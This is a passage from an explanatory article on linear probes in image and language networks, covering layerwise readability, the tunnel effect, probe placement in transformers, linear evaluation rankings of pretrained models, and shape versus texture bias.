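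This pooling discards where in the picture a filter responded, which matters little for the class but would ruin a probe for position. It also gives probes on the first blocks, which have 256 channels, only an eighth as many features as probes on the last blocks. Pooling the pixels in the same way would leave only the average red, green and blue, and no probe could use those three numbers to tell a thousand kinds of object apart.

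The error does not fall only because later blocks give the probes more channels. The 16 blocks have four different channel counts (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048), so most steps are between blocks with the same number of channels, and the error fell at those steps too. It rose only at the eighth block, where the count doubles from 512 to 1,024.

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random subset of 1,000 activations. This was a quarter of the about 4,000 activations at one layer and 0.2% of the 426,320 at another. They admit they found no fair solution, but most of the comparisons are reasonably even because 11 of the 17 probes sampled from more than 200,000 activations. After two weeks of training, the error again fell almost without interruption from the first probe to the last.

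With either shortcut, the probe is still a linear probe of the full layer, as it was with the averaging in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment. A good score is therefore evidence that the class is linearly readable, but a poor score may be due to the shortcut.

### Why the error falls so steadily

Training rewards only a network's final output, so the network could in principle keep the class unreadable until the last block and then make it readable in one step, as the added unit does in the XOR example. Alain and Bengio call the steady improvement from layer to layer an indirect consequence of what training requires of the last layer, and say the reasons for it deserve deeper investigation.

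Alain and Bengio see a connection between the smooth rise in readability across ResNet's layers and a 2017 paper by Jastrzebski and colleagues on residual connections, the short skip connections in a ResNet. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which encourages the network to refine its answer in small steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because readability rises almost as smoothly in Inception v3, which has no residual connections.

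Other researchers have measured how tightly each class clusters. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) uses the ratio

D_l = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

where Tr(Σ_W) is the spread of the layer-l activations around their class averages, and Tr(Σ_B) is the spread of those averages around the overall average. In trained networks, D falls by roughly the same factor at each layer. If it starts at 4 and each layer multiplies it by 0.7, it is about 0.11 after ten layers.

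The same paper proves that D falls at least this regularly in deep linear networks, which have no non-linear steps, if the trained weights meet certain conditions. But this proof can't explain why the error of linear probes falls. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so any linear probe on a later layer of such a network has an exact equivalent on the input. The classes can therefore get tighter from layer to layer without lowering the minimum error a linear probe could reach. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023), which proves a similar result, acknowledges that linear networks may not fully explain non-linear ones. It also finds that linear layers can replace the deeper layers of a non-linear network, which suggests that those layers mostly tighten classes that are already separate.

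Classes may separate with depth even in networks trained without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measured class separation in such networks, trained on MNIST, and found that it kept improving for tens of layers. Pictures of the same digit resemble each other, so a network that learns to summarise digits may separate the classes as a side effect. One shouldn't expect the same of classes whose pictures look less alike.

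Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, compare a network to a chain of blocks joined by springs and subject to friction, in which the stretch of each spring represents one layer's contribution to class separation. Their model reproduces what they observe in real networks, where the layers contribute equally or the shallow or deep ones contribute most, depending on how non-linear the network is and how noisy its training is. If they are right, a steady improvement in class separation from layer to layer is common because of how people usually build and train networks, and other settings should break that pattern.

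### Layers that stop improving

Just changing the picture size can break the pattern. *Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, both at the original size and enlarged to 224 and 1,024 pixels a side, which adds no information. At 32 pixels, the early layers did most to make the class readable and the later ones contributed little, while at 1,024 pixels the reverse was true.

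VGG16, an older network without skip connections, behaves similarly on small pictures. According to *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021), its probes stop improving from the eighth layer on. *Size Matters* (2021) reports that probes on these late layers are about as accurate as the whole network, and concludes that training has made the layers pass their input through nearly unchanged.

*Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) gives a rule for predicting where linear probes stop improving. A unit's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it, and it grows with each convolution. Once the receptive fields of the units feeding a layer cover the whole picture, the layer has no wider context to add, and probes stop improving. Removing such layers has not reduced accuracy in experiments. The paper calls this analysis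 an oversimplification. The rule also can't account for fully connected networks, where every unit's receptive field covers the whole picture from the first layer on, yet probes keep improving for several layers.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) proposed that large image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the result. They placed the start of the tunnel where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also tried 98%.

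| Network | Training data | Layer that reaches 95% | Layer that reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, more than half of the layers add almost nothing to the probe's accuracy. These later layers are called the tunnel, and the earlier layers, where accuracy rises, are called the extractor. The boundary is less clear in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where changing the accuracy threshold that defines it by three points moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

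The activations still change inside the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which the activations vary appreciably, and in VGG-19 and the fully connected network this count dropped to about the number of classes. The activations for pictures of the same class move closer together, and the class averages move further apart.

This compression suits the original task but makes the layers less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. A network that only has to tell ten classes apart can discard the differences between one truck and another, some of which would have helped to recognise a new kind of object. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

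The trained network still depends on its late layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's accuracy dropped sharply. A flat profile means only that a new linear classifier could do about as well at an earlier layer. The network's own output layer was trained on the tunnel's output.

They also trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each stage. Joining the first extractor to the second tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first five classes (92.0% before, 92.5% after), so the tunnel did not seem specific to its task. After the second stage, a new probe for the first five classes reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when that output was first passed through the first tunnel.

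### How general is the tunnel?

All of these networks learned from 32 × 32 pixel pictures. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested the idea on 64 networks with 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks learned 100 ImageNet classes, at sizes from 32 to 224 pixels. For each network, they fitted probes to every layer on eight other datasets and calculated

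r = 100 × (accuracy at the last layer before the output) / (accuracy at the best layer)

If the accuracy of probes for types of flower peaks at 60% in the middle of the network and falls to 45% at the end, r is 75, because 45 is 75% of 60. An r of 100 means there is no tunnel.

| Comparison | Average r |
|---|---|
| Trained without / with random crops and mirror images | 64.3 / 78.4 |
| VGG-style network with 17 / 11 layers | 69.4 / 89.2 |
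| VGG-style network with / without early steps that shrink the picture | 64.9 / 84.4 |

The number of classes mattered even more. With the training set held at 10,000 pictures, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding more pictures per class had little effect. Larger pictures also weakened it, though their effect on r was small.

Of the 64 networks, 39 had a strong tunnel (r below 80) and four had practically none (r of 95 or more). Harun and colleagues chose the settings to cover a range, and half of their experiments used no crops or mirror images, so these numbers don't show how common tunnels are in practice. They also probed eight widely used networks pretrained on the full 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. So Alain and Bengio's steadily falling profile is about what one would expect from a network with many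 classes and large pictures, and the long plateaus occur mainly with small datasets.

Harun and colleagues could not reproduce the swapping result. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on another 50. Replacing the first tunnel with the second cut accuracy on the first 50 classes from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. The late layers had therefore learned something specific to their classes. The two studies used different architectures, but the number of classes may matter more, since Masarczyk and colleagues had found that a tunnel trained on fewer classes did badly on a task with more.

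### The same classes in changed pictures

A network may also have to recognise its own classes in pictures that differ from its training data. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested which layer is best for this. The main experiment fitted linear probes to each layer of a frozen network on the network's original training data, then scored the probes on pictures with a distribution shift. A separate set of shifted pictures was used to choose the best layer.

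In two of the datasets, some groups of images are rare in training. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, with few blond men. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds. The score is the lowest accuracy on any group.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Probe on the last layer before the output | 79.4% | 56.0% |
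| Probe on the best earlier layer | 87.1% | 82.0% |

On CelebA, moving the probe to an earlier layer gains 26 points without changing the network or the probe's training data. The advantage nearly disappears when the probe learns from equal numbers of pictures from each group. The last layer then scores 92.9% on Waterbirds, against 93.0% for the best earlier layer, and 88.6% on CelebA, against 89.7%. A linear probe can therefore read hair colour almost as well from the last layer as from earlier ones, even for the rare groups, but a probe trained on unbalanced data finds the wrong weights for the last layer.

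Uselis and Oh suggest that the network may have memorised the training pictures from rare groups, such as blond men. For each group, they compared the average distance between training and test pictures with the average distance among training pictures. The mismatch for rare groups was largest at the last layer. A probe trained on that layer learns where the training pictures of blond men lie, but new pictures of blond men lie elsewhere.

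The gains were smaller for other kinds of shift. With added noise or blur, the best earlier layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. On variants of ImageNet, the gain was about 2 points for silhouettes and for pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, 0.9 points for unusually difficult photographs, and 0.3 points for drawings and other renditions. For the ImageNet variants, Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test pictures, which favours layers that score well by chance, so the two smallest gains may not be real.

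Choosing a layer normally requires some shifted data, which a user may not have. This data is barely needed on Waterbirds, because the layer just before the last gives 86.7%, close to the best result. On CelebA, the best layer is further back.

Uselis and Oh didn't pool the activations, so their probes on earlier layers had more inputs than those on later layers, the reverse of Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50 experiment. To check whether this imbalance explained the result, they reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to the 512 directions in which its activations vary most. They then trained and tested probes on distorted CIFAR-10 images.

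| Layer | Activations | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy, 512 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 remains the best, and its lead over layer 8 shrinks only from 5.4 to 4.7 points, so the number of features explains little of it. On undistorted pictures, accuracy still peaked at or near the last layer, as in Alain and Bengio's experiments.

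Large pretrained networks show a similar dependence on the data. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language network processes words. They found that deeper layers did worse mainly because the new data differed from the pretraining data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) lists the proposed explanations for the decline, including the tunnel effect and neural collapse, the tendency of the final layers to shrink each class towards its average.

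## Comparing pretrained networks by their probe scores

Researchers also use probes to decide which of several pretrained networks is best. In linear evaluation, they freeze each network, fit a linear probe to its representations of a labelled dataset, usually ImageNet, and use the probe's accuracy on test pictures to rank the networks as a whole.

### How linear evaluation became the standard test

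The method suits self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels and so cannot name classes themselves. SimCLR, which Google researchers released in 2020, learned to give similar representations to two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. A linear classifier on its frozen features was right on 76.5% of ImageNet's test pictures. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, reached about 85%. Meta's DINO, which learned from pictures alone, reached 80.1% the same year, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). Its successors closed the gap to networks that learn from captions, as Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, reported:

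| Network | Learned from | Linear score, ImageNet | Same pictures, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | pictures and captions | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | pictures and captions | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| DINOv3 | pictures | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| DINOv2 | pictures | 87.3% | 89.9% |

With 50,000 test pictures, PEcore's lead of 0.9 points over DINOv3 is too large to be chance. But the lead disappears when the answers are scored against revised labels, so it may reflect quirks in ImageNet's original labels more than better object recognition.

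### From a high score to a good network

To conclude from a higher linear score that one network is better than another, one has to assume that:

1. the ranking would be the same if the probe read a different part of each network,
2. it would be the same with a different kind of probe,
3. accuracy on ImageNet stands for accuracy on other pictures and classes, and
4. a network whose frozen features suit a linear classifier is also the better one to fine-tune or to build into a larger system.

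The third assumption is doubtful even before anyone tests a second dataset, because Meta pretrained both networks, without labels, on pictures like those in the ImageNet test. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Meta assembled DINOv2's pretraining pictures by searching the web for images similar to those in the training sets of several benchmarks, including ImageNet, and then removed near-duplicates of the test pictures. For DINOv3, Meta included some of ImageNet in the pretraining data.

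### Reading a different part of the network

Most of these networks are vision transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. Many also keep one extra list, the summary token, which gathers information about the whole picture. A stack of blocks then updates the lists. Each block works in two steps:

- **Attention.** The block normalises the lists, which means rescaling them to a common size, and lets each patch take in information from the others. It adds the result to the patch's existing list.
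- **Feedforward.** The block normalises the lists again. From each one it forms a larger number of weighted sums, often four times as many as the list has entries, and applies a non-linear rule to each sum. It then combines the results into a list of the original length and adds that to the existing list.

A linear evaluation normally uses the output of the last block, but a probe can use any intermediate result, such as the normalised input to the feedforward step or the feedforward activations just after the non-linear function.

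Odonnat and colleagues compared eight such places in one vision transformer with 86 million weights, using 11 datasets and reading only the summary token. With the best layer chosen for each place, the feedforward activations scored highest on seven datasets. They scored 63.4% on pictures with speckle noise, against 59.8% for the block output. But on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures they scored 85.3%, against 92.1% for the block output.

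*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a larger study by the same group, fitted more than 144,000 linear probes, nearly 90,000 of them on 15 vision networks. These networks came from four families and had 22 million to 7 billion weights. The 18 datasets ranged from flowers and pet breeds to satellite pictures and microscope images of cells. This time, the probes read an average over the patches instead of the summary token. The feedforward activations gave the best score in 64.8% of the 270 pairings of a network with a dataset. Block outputs, at any depth, were best in only 5.9%.

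Reading from a better place helps some networks more than others, so it can change their ranking. The table shows results for two supervised transformers (ViT), averaged over all 18 datasets, and for three networks with about 300 million weights on photographs from wildlife cameras. AIMv2 is a network from Apple that learned to predict image patches and text in sequence.

| Where the probe reads | ViT, 86 million weights | ViT, 632 million weights | AIMv2, wildlife | DINOv2, wildlife | DINOv3, wildlife |
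|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the last block | 61.8% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 70.1% | 67.1% |
| Feedforward activations of the last block | 55.2% | 63.4% | 71.4% | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Best place for each network and dataset | 65.2% | 64.3% | 73.5% | 73.2% | 72.8% |

The larger ViT is 1.4 points worse than the smaller one or 8.2 points better, depending on where the networks are read. On the wildlife pictures, the order of the three networks reverses completely, and they score nearly the same when each is read at its best place.

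Larger differences are more stable. Averaged over the 18 datasets, the mid-sized DINOv2 beats the ViT of the same size by 10 to 12 points wherever the probe reads. The largest DINOv3 and the largest AIMv2 come first and second in all three comparisons. A ten-point gap between two networks is therefore good evidence that the classes really are more readable in one than in the other, while a gap of one or two points may only reflect where the probe reads.

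### When the place matters most

The researchers defined a dataset's transfer difficulty as the standard probe's average error over all 15 networks. Reading from the best place instead of the standard one helped more on more difficult datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between gain and difficulty. They interpret this as a sign that where the probe reads matters more when the new pictures differ from the pretraining data.

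Part of this correlation is built in, because there is little to gain on a dataset where the standard probe is nearly perfect. The pattern is much less clear when the gains are measured as a share of the errors. For the mid-sized DINOv2, probing at the best place removes 19% of the errors on food photographs, 21% on quick line drawings and 6% on the microscope images, the hardest dataset. The researchers picked the best place using the test pictures, which makes the gains somewhat too high, so they describe them as upper bounds.

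In another experiment, which avoids the first problem, they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. The best layer moved earlier as the damage grew. A limit on how much accuracy can improve would not cause this shift, so the shift is better evidence that a difference between the training and test pictures favours earlier layers.

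In practice, nobody can use the test set to choose where to read a network. Always reading the last block's feedforward activations improved on the standard probe in 63.7% of the pairings and recovered 41.9% of the available gain. Reading these activations at the best layer would have recovered 78.1%, but finding that layer requires the test results.

It is not clear why the feedforward activations do so well. One possible reason is that they contain more numbers than the block output, typically four times as many, which gives a linear probe more to work with. To test this, the researchers also probed the weighted sums just before the non-linear rule, which are equally numerous, and these did worse than the block output. But this doesn't rule out size as the reason, because weighted sums of the shorter list that enters the feedforward step add nothing for a linear probe, while the non-linear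 rule creates new features, as the added unit did in the XOR example. Probing a random quarter of the feedforward activations would test the role of size more fairly.

### Middle layers in language models

Probe scores for language models also depend on where the network is read, and depth matters more in these models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks that represent a whole text as a single list of numbers, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

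Skean and colleagues link this to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of its input from the pieces before it. They measure how compressed a layer's representation of a text is with an entropy,

S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the representation's total size (its sum of squares) that lies along its i-th main direction. S is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, an autoregressive language model, S drops sharply in the middle layers. In BERT, which reads the whole text at once, it stays high. Skean and colleagues then probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose up to the last layer in four of them and peaked in the middle only in AIM, the one autoregressive network.

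Odonnat and colleagues object that the pretraining data for these vision networks included ImageNet. On other datasets, they found that middle layers can score best in a non-autoregressive ViT. When they fine-tuned that network on each new dataset and probed it again, accuracy rose towards the last layer. Skean and colleagues' own language results also fit poorly with their explanation, since middle layers beat the last one in BERT too. Autoregressive training may strengthen the effect but does not seem necessary for it.

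The larger study by Odonnat's group covers nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. For eight of the nine, the best place to probe was the normalised input to the feedforward step, somewhere in the middle of the network. Always probing this input at 60% of the depth raised accuracy by 2.4 points on average and recovered 86% of the available gain. Probing the block output at the same depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points.

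| Where the probe reads | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the last block | 57.6% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Normalised feedforward input at 60% depth | 61.1% | 61.1% | 62.3% |

At the standard place, Qwen3 8B scores lower than a Gemma model with about an eighth as many weights, and at the other place the two are level. Some of the advantage of normalised activations may come from the fitting procedure. The vision probes standardised all activations first, but the language benchmark apparently does not. It also fits each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label in at most 100 steps, which is easier when the activations are already on a common scale.

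### Using a different probe

The standard linear probe reads one list of numbers from one layer. An attentive probe learns which of many lists to use. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, built one that reads every layer of a vision transformer at once. From each layer it takes the summary token and the average over the patches, which gives 24 lists for a network with 12 layers. If h_i is the i-th list, the probe computes

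a_i = exp(q · K h_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · K h_j / √d)

and passes the sum Σ_i a_i V h_i to a linear classifier. Training adjusts the query q, which has d entries, and the matrices K and V. The weights a_i add up to one. If three lists have scores of 2, 1 and 0 inside the exponential, for example, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores depend on the activations, so the probe can rely on different layers for different pictures. The actual probe runs several copies of this calculation side by side and combines their results.

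Ciernik and colleagues tested nine networks from the CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised ViT families on 20 datasets. Their probe was on average 5.5 points more accurate than a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. They also tried an attentive probe on all the patches of the last layer. The table shows averages over the nine networks.

| Dataset | Linear probe, last summary token | Attentive probe, all layers | Attentive probe, all patches of the last layer |
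|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.4% | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Pet breeds | 94.0% | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Satellite pictures | 93.9% | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Eye disease in diabetes | 45.8% | +6.9 | +1.9 |
| Traffic signs | 71.5% | +13.5 | +18.0 |
| House numbers | 56.1% | +27.3 | +30.3 |

House numbers alone account for about a quarter of the average gain. A linear probe scores only 56% on them, while an attentive probe on the same last layer gets about 86%. The linear score is misleading here because the digits were readable from the patches, but the summary token did not hold them in a form that a linear probe could use.

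Giving a linear probe all the layers at once is less reliable. When Ciernik and colleagues joined the outputs of all the layers into one list, accuracy rose by 24 points on house numbers but fell by 2 points on pet breeds and 1.6 on aircraft models. A linear probe can easily overfit with so many inputs.

The gains also differ between families of networks. Smaller CLIP networks gained more than the large one, while in DINOv2 the gain grew with size. An attentive probe therefore narrows the gaps between CLIP networks of different sizes and widens those between DINOv2 networks. The dispute over probe size matters less here than when the question is what a network has computed, because someone choosing a network for a practical task mainly cares whether the network and probe together work on new pictures.

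For tasks that need an outline rather than a label, a small non-linear probe can achieve most of the performance the network can offer. *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026) compares ways to trace a chamber of the heart in ultrasound videos. On frozen DINOv3 features, a small decoder outperformed a linear probe and reached an overlap score of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the network's last block as well raised the score only to 0.910. In this case, the linear probe scored lower mostly because of the probe itself, not because the network was frozen.

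### Linear and fine-tuned rankings

Masked autoencoders are the best-known case in which linear evaluation picks the wrong network for fine-tuning. They learn by filling in pictures from which most of the patches have been removed. He and colleagues introduced them in 2022 and compared them with MoCo v3, a self-supervised method related to SimCLR. These are the ImageNet results for networks with about 300 million weights:

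| Network | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 75.8% | 85.9% |

The linear score can even change a lot while the fine-tuned score barely moves. During pretraining, a second network, the decoder, turns the masked autoencoder's representations back into pixels. When He and colleagues lengthened the decoder from one block to eight, the linear score rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only rose from 84.8% to 84.9%. They attribute this to the last layers of the main network, which have to specialise in reconstructing pixels when the decoder is short. This specialisation makes the classes harder to read from those layers, but fine-tuning can easily undo it.

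The way masked autoencoders store information probably also hurts their linear scores. Unlike the training of CLIP and DINOv2, their training does not push them to gather information about the picture in a summary token. Ciernik and colleagues found that attending directly to the patches helps masked autoencoders more than it helps the other families.

### What a linear score predicts

A network's linear score on ImageNet is a good guide to how well a linear classifier will do on new photographs of the same classes. Siméoni and colleagues tested eight self-supervised or caption-trained networks, and one that combines several others, on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with ImageNet's classes. The networks ranked almost the same as on ImageNet. This is useful for anyone who wants to classify everyday objects with little compute, because many linear classifiers can share one frozen network.

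The ranking changes with other tasks, including other linear evaluations such as the species test in the table. The landmark and tracking tests don't involve training a probe. The landmark test is to find other pictures of the same building by comparing summary tokens. The tracking test is to follow an object through a video by matching patches, given the object's outline in the first frame.

| Network | ImageNet, linear | Plant and animal species, linear | Landmarks | Tracking |
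|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 87.0 | 32.7 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 25.1 | 62.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 60.7 | 83.3 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 58.2 | 76.6 |

The two networks with the highest ImageNet scores are far behind on landmarks and tracking. Much of the difference probably arises because captions usually name the kind of thing in a picture but rarely record exactly where its edges are or which particular building it is. Siméoni and colleagues say that simple probes are not enough to assess what a network can contribute to a larger system, so they also trained bigger decoders on frozen DINOv3 features for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth.

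A higher ImageNet score for a vision network may not help a larger system at all if the network keeps training as part of that system. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained models that answer questions about pictures by combining a vision network with a language network. Pretraining the vision network for longer raised its ImageNet accuracy but not the combined model's average score on 16 sets of questions, even when they ignored the extra computation used for pretraining. A vision network that started from random weights and trained together with the language network did about as well as a pretrained one. The pretrained vision networks in the main comparison also kept learning during joint training, so those with less pretraining had a chance to catch up.

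## Properties an image classifier was never trained to name

Conneau and colleagues probed translation networks for tense, although nobody had trained those networks to report it. Researchers can probe an image classifier in the same way. Its training labels name only the pictured object, so shape, texture, colour, position and distance affect training only as far as they help with the name. Such a property might still be readable, either because it is a clue to the class or because the architecture happens to preserve it. Training could also make it harder to read, since distinguishing red mugs from blue ones does not help a network give both the same name.

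### Pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

In most photographs, shape and texture indicate the same class, so a score for "elephant" doesn't show whether the network relied on the outline or the skin. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with style transfer, an algorithm that can repaint a picture of a knife with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called such a picture a knife, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly called it an elephant.

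Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether these networks had discarded information about shape altogether. They took 1,200 of the repainted pictures, with 16 classes of shape and 16 of texture, and fitted linear probes to two frozen ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. One probe predicted the shape and another the texture. The scores below are for probes on the last convolutional layer. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

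| Network | Network's own answer matches the shape | Network's own answer matches the texture | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

ResNet-50's output matched the shape in fewer than one picture in six, but a linear probe could identify the shape in two thirds of the pictures. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, although the network's output matched the texture more often.

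Probes identified shape less accurately near the output. In AlexNet, the probe's accuracy on shape fell through the fully connected layers while its accuracy on texture rose. In ResNet-50, accuracy on shape fell when the network averaged each channel over all positions. An outline depends largely on where edges lie, and averaging discards most of that information.

Comparing a network's answers with those of its probes is partly unfair to the network, because the probes were trained on repainted pictures and the network only on ordinary ones. The comparison between shape and texture is also uneven. Hermann and colleagues had ten source pictures for each shape and three for each texture, and they held out one of each, which put 40% of the repainted pictures in the test set. That implies about a quarter of the test pictures had an outline that was new to the probe, while five sixths had a new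 texture. AlexNet's higher score for shape may therefore reflect an easier test. Comparisons between layers don't have this problem, because every layer was tested on the same pictures.

A probe can also read a property that is only a minor part of a representation. Hermann and colleagues classified each picture by its five nearest neighbours in the last layer before the output of another ResNet-50. The resulting label matched the picture's texture but not its shape 60.5% of the time, and its shape but not its texture 4.3% of the time. Distances between pictures in that layer therefore depend much more on texture than on shape, but a linear probe can still read shape by weighting the activations that vary with it.

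### Do these networks really depend on texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the repainted pictures exaggerate the role of texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture appears all over the picture and the shape in only one place. The "texture" also includes colours and pieces of outline. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

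Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of its accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept.

| Change to the picture | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth away fine texture | 80% | |
| Cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces | 83% | |
| Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffle the pieces | 28% | 76% |

The network could still classify images that had lost their overall outline and fine texture, but not images that had lost local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% in the hardest condition, so the weakness isn't built into the architecture.

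These changes are not equally strong, though. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape. The network might have lost more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than either title. When shape and texture conflict in the repainted pictures, standard ImageNet networks mostly classify by texture, and on ordinary photographs they also need local shape. We would therefore expect a probe to be able to read shape from these networks.

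The preference for texture depends heavily on the training images. ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, which often cut off part of an object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on centred crops, the share of answers matching shape, out of those matching either shape or texture, rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%.

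### What training does to colour, shape and texture

Nobody knows exactly how shape, texture and colour correlate with the classes in ImageNet, so Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures in which they could control these correlations. Each picture contained one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and tilt. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three properties, with seven possible answers, and then fitted linear probes for all three to the frozen networks. They also probed the untrained networks.

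All three properties were already readable from the untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, and accuracy for colour was perfect at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Colour's high accuracy isn't surprising, because a red triangle makes the picture redder on average wherever it appears, and random weighted sums of pixels will preserve that difference.

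Training made the named property more readable, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other two became less readable than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. For example, a network trained to name shapes lost some of the colour information that was readable in the untrained network. Comparison with an untrained network can therefore reveal that training has weakened a property, as well as help discount a high score.

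Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on datasets in which two properties predicted the label equally well. In one dataset, each shape had its own colour, so that every triangle might be red, and either property was enough to get the label right. They ran the probes on pictures in which shape and colour were no longer matched. Colour was almost perfectly readable and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's layers, shape was even less readable than before training, although it had predicted the label perfectly in the training data. When shape and texture were matched instead, shape was more readable than texture. Colour was therefore the most readable, followed by shape and then texture, which was also the order in the untrained networks.

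When half of the triangles were red, training the network to name shapes made colour less readable, by about as much as when colour and shape were unrelated. Colour became slightly more readable than in the untrained network only when the two matched 90% of the time. So one can't assume that a network has made a property readable just because the property often goes together with the class.

The most extreme result comes from an experiment that used lists of 32 bits instead of images. Half of the bits contained an easy clue to the label, which a weighted sum could read, and the other half contained an XOR clue, which needs a hidden layer. A small network relied more on the easy clue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the XOR clue matched it 90% of the time. The XOR clue was then hard to read from the last hidden layer, even for a probe with its own hidden layer.

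These networks were trained on a few thousand artificial pictures in seven classes, so the results may not fully apply to networks trained on ImageNet. For instance, shape beat texture here, while ImageNet networks mostly classify the repainted pictures by texture. Harun and colleagues found that training on more classes preserves more of the information other tasks need, which suggests that a network with a thousand classes would suppress unneeded properties less.

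### Outlines, pixel by pixel

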